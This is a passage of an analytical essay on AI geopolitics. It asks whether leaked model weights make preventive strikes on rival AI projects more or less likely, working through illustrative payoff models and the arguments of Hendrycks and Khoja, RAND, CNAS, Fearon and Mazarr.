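Iran's enemies would make real progress by seizing the uranium in the tunnels at Isfahan, even if they never found the rest, but seizing leaked weights would achieve nothing unless the attacker got every copy. Force should therefore work less well against weights than against nuclear programmes, where strikes have achieved only modest delays even though the main ingredient is scarce, heavy and impossible to copy.

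Computing power is more like uranium in this respect, since chips are physical objects. But unlike enriched uranium, AI chips can be rented by the hour through the cloud, and ordinary companies buy them in huge numbers for civilian use. Before the war, the IAEA could account for Iran's uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. No international agency counts chips that way, so an attacker would know much less about how many its rival had left.

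The supply of new chips is a better target than existing chips. A few factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips, so they are a bottleneck like the heavy-water plant in Norway. But only Germany's nuclear programme depended on that plant, so the Allies could bomb it without harming their own. An American attack on the Taiwanese factories would cut off America's supply of chips as well as its rival's.

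## Does the prospect of leakage make an early attack on an AI project more likely?

Leakage can make a leader more or less willing to attack a rival, depending on whether that rival or others are likely to copy the leader's technology. In Bas and Coe's model of two states, the leader is more willing to attack when its rival is more likely to copy the technology. But a leader with many rivals gains little by attacking one of them, because another will probably end the monopoly anyway.

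### When the motive is strongest

Suppose the AI monopoly is worth 5 a year to the leading state. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that gives the usual total of V = 100. The monopoly ends as soon as anyone copies the capability. The target would do this at a yearly rate λ, and the other rivals together at a yearly rate μ. A strike costs C = 20 and stops the target for good, but has no effect on the others. The monopoly is then worth 5/(0.05 + λ + μ) without a strike and 5/(0.05 + μ) after one, so the attacker's gain is

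5/(0.05 + μ) − 5/(0.05 + λ + μ) − 20.

These numbers are illustrative, like the earlier ones. In the table, the other rivals together copy at a quarter of the target's rate. Weak security at the leader's laboratories would probably raise both rates.

| Average time until the target copies | Average time until another rival does | Value of the monopoly without a strike | Value after a strike | Gain after paying the cost of 20 |
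|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 400 years | 80.0 | 95.2 | −4.8 |
| 50 years | 200 years | 66.7 | 90.9 | 4.2 |
| 10 years | 40 years | 28.6 | 66.7 | 18.1 |
| 5 years | 20 years | 16.7 | 50.0 | 13.3 |
| 2 years | 8 years | 7.4 | 28.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 4 years | 3.8 | 16.7 | −7.2 |

The leader gains most from a strike when the target would take about 11 years to copy the capability. If copying would take the target a century, a strike would prevent little. If it would take a year, the target is an immediate threat to the monopoly, but the other actors are only about four years from having the capability too, which is too little time for the leader to make up its losses from the strike.

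Whether a strike on the target is worthwhile depends heavily on how soon the others would copy the capability. If they never would, the strike is worthwhile as long as the target would copy it within 80 years on average. If the others would take 20 years, the strike is worthwhile only if the target is within 15 years of success, and if they would take ten, only if it is within about four and a half. If the others need five years or less, attacking the target alone is never worthwhile, even if it is about to succeed.

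For leakage to make an early attack more likely, the attack must also be able to stop the spread. If the other rivals could copy only from the target, striking it one year before it succeeds would gain about 75 instead of losing 7. A rival that usually publishes its weights is therefore a more tempting target than one that keeps them secret, but only until it publishes.

An early attack is most attractive when the leader expects the capability to spread, nobody else has it yet, and the likely copiers are few enough to stop. The opportunity may remain even after a theft, because a thief without enough computing power still needs time before it can use the capability effectively.

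Better security can make an attack more attractive. If the leader improves its security so that the target would need ten years instead of one to obtain its capability, a strike that would have lost 7 now gains 18. If the target would need a century, the strike is a net loss again. The leader still has good reason to improve security, because doing so makes its monopoly worth more even without a war. But the danger is greatest when a government has protected its laboratories against most rivals and still fears the most capable one.

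### States that fear being left behind

The prospect of copying the leader's capability gives a state that is behind a reason to wait. Suppose the state loses 5 a year while only the leader has the capability, and destroying the leader's project for good would mean a one-time loss of 20. If the state discounts future losses at 5% a year and would succeed in copying the capability at a yearly rate λ, its expected loss from waiting is 5/(0.05 + λ). This is more than 20, which would favor attacking, only if copying would take longer than five years on average.

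In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing those rivals' best models. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Khoja works with him.

A leader that secures its weights may therefore be less tempted to attack but more likely to be attacked. With these numbers and no third party, the leader has a reason to strike if its rival would copy the capability within 80 years, and the rival has a reason to strike if copying would take more than five years. If copying would take between five and 80 years, each has a reason to attack the other.

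The five-year limit holds only if a late copy is still useful. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI systems that do AI research without human help could produce superintelligence in months to years, and that a state with sole access to it could dominate everyone else. If so, a copy that arrived a few years later might be worthless. A state that believed this could safely wait only if it were confident of stealing the model almost immediately.

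*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, advises the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and also to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The interventions it raises include strikes on Chinese data centres. The United States would have less need to strike if it were more confident that it could steal the technology.

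CNAS also argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power to become dominant, and might fail. The longer this took, the more time there would be for theft. The report divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. The state that is behind seems most likely to attack just before the leader gets AGI, and the leader seems most likely to attack while it alone has AGI. Once both have it, neither has a monopoly to prevent or preserve, though each may still fear the other.

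### Copies that nobody knows about

So far, the leader has known who holds the capability. In reality, thieves hide what they have taken. Suppose an average of two outside groups would by now have stolen the weights and be able to use them, and that the leader notices each theft with probability d. If the thefts are independent and the leader has noticed none, the chance that there are no hidden copies is e^(−2(1 − d)). As before, the strike raises the target's chance of failure by 0.8, so its expected gain is

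80 × e^(−2(1 − d)) − 20.

If the leader notices 90 per cent of thefts, there is an 82 per cent chance that no hidden copies exist, and the strike gains about 45. If it notices half, the strike gains 9. If it notices only a fifth, the strike loses 4. A government that believes it notices 90 per cent of thefts, but notices only a fifth, would therefore expect to gain about 45 from an attack that loses 4 on average.

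Catching the target stealing can mislead a government further. The discovery suggests that the government must strike before the target can use what it stole, but it is also evidence that security is poor and that others have got in. Suppose a government thinks its laboratory is equally likely to be secure, with an average of 0.5 thefts, or leaky, with an average of three, and that it notices half of all thefts. Before it discovers any theft, it should put the chance that there are no hidden copies at about 65 per cent. After it discovers one, it should lower that to about 43 per cent. The strike's expected gain then falls from 32 to 14, just when the pressure to attack is likely to be greatest.

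Secret copies of a model's weights do not deter an attack. A third state that had stolen the weights could show that attacking the main rival was pointless by revealing its copy. It would probably stay silent, because if it spoke up, it would lose its source and might become the next target. The leading state could therefore start a war to save a monopoly that had already ended.

Governments may know just as little about what their rivals are building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that although major powers follow one another's AI development closely, they may not see enough for deterrence to work. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Jason Ross Arnold the related objection that sudden advances could catch states off guard. They agree that this makes conflict more likely, but blame the race to superintelligence itself, and they propose inspections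 and other ways to verify what rivals are doing. Inspectors can count data centres and check what runs in them, but they have no comparable way to show that a stolen file does not exist.

### Releasing the weights as insurance

A state that expects an attack could publish its AI model's weights first. If the attacker wants to preserve or prevent a monopoly, publication removes the reason for war, because everyone with enough computing power can then use the model. Publication also ensures that the state can recover the model if it loses its own copies.

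Publication does not protect the state's data centres, chips or engineers. It also does little to reassure an attacker that fears this particular government.

A state that publishes its model gives up its lead, the income from selling access, and its power to decide who may use the model. It also gives the potential attacker a copy. Suppose an attack would do the state 100 units of harm and publishing would do it 30. Publishing is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 30 percentage points. A state racing for a decisive advantage would value its lead much more highly, so it would be reluctant to publish even if the danger of attack was great.

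Publishing might also give other governments a reason for war. A government that shared Fearon's fear of AI-assisted biological weapons might attack to prevent the release, even if it had no interest in a monopoly. Announcing a release in advance would therefore be dangerous, because an attack could still prevent it. A state that wanted this kind of insurance would do better to publish without warning.

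A state that threatens to publish only if it is attacked can keep its lead in peacetime. If the attacker has no other rivals and the release would certainly let someone else end its monopoly, the threat deters the strike when the attacker thinks the state is more than 75 per cent likely to carry it out. The threat is more believable because a state that has lost its data centres has little left to lose by publishing. But the attacker might cut the state's internet connections first. To guard against this, the state could leave copies abroad with people instructed to release them, though those people might act on a false alarm or a thief might find the copies.

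Sharing the weights with a few allies gives away less. The allies could return a copy after an attack, and the attacker would have to consider how they would react. But each ally's network would be another place to steal the weights from, and the attacker might attack the allies too.

Sharing the capability could also help a leader that fears attack by the states behind it, because it would remove much of what those states fear. Mueller's inducements include technology-sharing agreements, which would be a controlled version of this. Partners might, for example, get access to a model under agreed limits without receiving its weights. But a state that fears the leader would get little reassurance from access that the leader can cut off.

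No government appears to have released a frontier model to protect itself from attack, but states have other reasons to favour open-weight models. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that Chinese experts see long-term advantages in open models, even less powerful ones, because such models can win influence over AI networks around the world. China may therefore gain some protection from attack without having planned to. A rival would still have more reason to attack over any better models that Chinese companies keep secret than over the ones they publish.

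### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang combine Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, their plan for deterrence by threatened sabotage, with competitiveness and nonproliferation. Mazarr summarizes competitiveness as ensuring that others do not reach superintelligence first. Nonproliferation is meant to keep advanced chips and dangerous capabilities from spreading uncontrolled, above all to terrorists.

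Under Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal, states would agree on escalation ladders, so that an early warning might be a minor disruption and only continued defiance would bring serious damage. They would tie their threats to particular activities, chiefly fully autonomous AI research, and regularly discuss where the limits lie. Hendrycks and Khoja see this as a temporary arrangement, lasting some years while states built an inspection system. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, because in both cases the saboteur acts before the danger arrives instead of retaliating afterwards.

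Stopping autonomous research before it produces a superintelligent model avoids part of the copying problem, because nobody can steal weights that do not exist yet, but the methods and the people who know them can still spread. If another developer is close behind, sabotage only changes who builds such a model first, so states would have to threaten every leading project.

The proposal therefore depends on one project getting far ahead. Wildeford criticises it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney object that the United States and China are probably only months apart, so it is doubtful that either could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country which automated its AI research could speed it up so much that rivals would never catch up. If they are right, a small lead before automation matters far more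 than the gaps between today's models suggest. Otherwise, leakage and competition would probably keep any lead too short to justify an attack.

The nonproliferation part of the strategy conflicts with what Hendrycks and Khoja write about Russia. If the hope of stealing AI helps stop weaker states from going to war, perfect security against every government could make war more likely. Nonproliferation and preventing war are compatible if governments focus on keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and offer rival states some other assurance, such as inspections or shared access. In practice, though, measures that stop a skilled terrorist group might also stop a weak government.

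In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation published one of the best-known critiques. As Mazarr recalls it, they argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that intelligence about the other side's progress would be too poor to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. In their view, each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a conflict.

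Another of the critique's objections, as Hendrycks and Khoja describe it, is that the threat may not deter anyone. A state that halts its AI project would lose much the same as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to finish first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can be useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its hostile intentions by fortifying its laboratories.

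The argument over targets depends on what the saboteur is trying to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat for states to bury easily. This is a good argument if the saboteur wants to delay the training of a new model. But a rival that only needs to run a model it has already copied can spread the work over many smaller sites, which makes the RAND objection much stronger.

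David Abecassis argues that automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals would have months to years under most projections, and that inspections would allow states to set earlier limits. But earlier limits would apply when a project is further from success, which makes it less certain that stopping the project will prevent anything and more likely that others will have caught up by the time it would have finished.

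### How likely is a preventive attack?

Hendrycks and Khoja write that if states are rational and do not cooperate, "escalation is unavoidable". Burdette and Demelash, however, consider war improbable. They draw on the bargaining literature to set out the variables that shape the risk of preventive war, and apply them to AGI in political terms, leaving technical forecasts aside.

RAND later published a version called *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. It keeps the preprint's conclusion but replaces "preventive war" with "preventive military action", and finds that "preventive attacks" are likelier to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. It still calls the probability of war low. The new wording is more useful because it covers limited strikes and leaves open whether they would lead to war. A state that would never risk war with a major power might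 still consider a strike from which it expected to lose only 20.

The prospect of leakage matters most in the scenario that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely, because a leader with a monopoly may conclude that attacking now is its last chance to keep that monopoly. The risk of war could therefore be low overall but much higher for a short period, between the first credible signs of copying and the point when other actors can use the capability effectively.

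The newsletter Import AI concludes from the RAND research that if leaders are more likely to attack when they believe in very powerful AI, explaining such AI to them could make war more likely, although keeping them uninformed seems even worse. Intelligence agencies could face the same problem with leaks, because warning a leader that a rival is about to steal the weights may encourage an attack, especially if the warning leaves out how many others may already have them.

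In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon questions whether the monopoly would be worth so much. He points out that North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. A state with AGI would face the same obstacle against any rival with well-protected nuclear forces. Even a perfect missile defence might not remove this obstacle, because the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country. Fearon concludes that getting AGI first is unlikely to bring a military advantage large enough to justify a pre-emptive attack or an intensive arms race.

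On this argument, V should be lower in the illustrative numbers. Against a single rival, a strike that raises the chance of keeping the monopoly by 0.8 is worthwhile only if the monopoly is worth more than 25. Nuclear weapons also raise C. If a strike had a 1 per cent chance of provoking retaliation that cost the attacker 10,000, its expected cost would rise by 100, as much as the monopoly is worth. No plausible rate of copying would then make the strike worthwhile.

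Fearon also warns against imagining AGI with unlimited powers. If analysts may assume it can do anything the laws of physics allow, he argues, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AGI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. His argument is a good answer to claims about unstoppable weapons, but it does less to address the danger that leaders will believe those claims, which Mueller emphasises in the same volume.

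Fearon guesses that if several states get AGI, it will help defenders more than attackers in conventional war. Better surveillance and targeting would make it harder to cross open ground, and both sides might doubt their own weapons if hackers could have broken into them. Wider access to AGI could then make wars of conquest less tempting, as well as ending the monopoly. But a one-sided cyber advantage could favour the attacker, at least for a while.

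Two other contributors to the volume disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that speed is dangerous because it leads competitors to neglect safety and security. A faster race would give states less time to decide on an attack, but the poor security Brundage describes would also help rivals steal the weights. Depending on how many rivals can use them, the theft could bring a leader to the point where a strike gains most, or past it.

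### Resilience and restraint

States can also make an attack on their AI projects less likely. Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues groups the options much as theories of deterrence do. A state can make an attack less effective by hardening, hiding or duplicating its projects. It can threaten retaliation, although that works poorly against cyberattacks and sabotage because the victim may not know who was responsible. Or it can offer rivals transparency and other benefits that make peace more attractive than attacking.

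Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the first of these approaches in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to build defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A state that can tolerate a rival's AGI has less need to keep the rival from copying its own. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down, so it depends less than the alternatives on guessing how far AI will spread.

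Resilience and the spread of AI reinforce each other as protections against a strike. In the earlier example with four rivals, the attacker gained about 21 from striking one of them when each of the other three had a 20 per cent chance of success. If resilience halves the strike's effect on its target, from 0.8 to 0.4, the gain falls to about 0.5. The two protections together therefore remove almost all of the motive in this example, although neither is enough on its own.

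Some arrangements that make an AI project more resilient to attack also make theft easier. Backup copies in many places help a state recover, but they give spies more places to steal from. A state could reduce this risk by dispersing its computers while keeping the weights in a few well-guarded locations, but an attacker could then try to destroy those locations.

Mazarr proposes a broader plan called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect society against the dangers of AI. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. Like nuclear deterrence in the Cold War, his plan depends on neither side expecting to win by striking first.

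Mazarr's proposal is based on the view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. One country might lead in some fields and lag in others, and turning AI advances into new products or weapons would take years. There would then be no single moment at which a rival gained permanent control, and no obvious last chance to attack. This view fits an AI industry where capabilities spread within months better than one where a single laboratory suddenly pulls far ahead of all its competitors. Mazarr admits that leaders who believed such a moment was coming might act on that belief even if it was wrong.

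Mazarr disagrees most clearly with Hendrycks and Khoja about fortifying AI projects. Mazarr wants states to hide, disperse and harden them so that an attack would fail. Hendrycks and Khoja want to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation, and would treat it as evidence of hostile intent if the state also refused inspections and negotiations. A government that misjudges the danger can destroy a project that is left vulnerable, but trying to make projects invulnerable may lead a state that fears being left behind to attack while they are still under construction.

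### What the two-country models leave out

Most formal models of the AGI race include only two countries. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one of the two will develop AGI. Each country chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. The winner receives a payoff, and the other country receives a smaller benefit from adopting the technology later. If being first is worth more than the added risk, both countries tend to speed up, even where both would be better off slowing down together.

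In Abraham and colleagues' model, leakage would probably raise B and lower A, because the second country could catch up sooner. Coming first would then matter less, and cooperation would become easier. But neither country can attack in the model, so it cannot show whether the leader would use force to keep B low.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage to the options available to the rivals. The United States and China would achieve the highest growth by cooperating, but in the simplest version of the game, each does better by sabotaging the other, even if the other cooperates. The incentives become worse when Root adds decisive new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes. The result for repeated play is somewhat surprising, because in many games, players who expect to meet again can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish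 cheating.

Root adds risks that accumulate over time, including misuse, loss of control and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. If both countries expect to suffer when dangerous AI reaches terrorists, each has a reason to prefer a joint effort to continued sabotage. Fearon makes a similar argument, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union came to share an interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. But he expects AI to be much harder to control because it has so many valuable civilian uses and is difficult to monitor.

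Such an agreement, like an attack, would have to come early. Two leading countries can contain a capability that only they possess, but they cannot recall weights that others already hold. Neither country can be sure that the other will wait for an agreement, and a leader that expects to lose its monopoly within a few years may decide that a strike is quicker.
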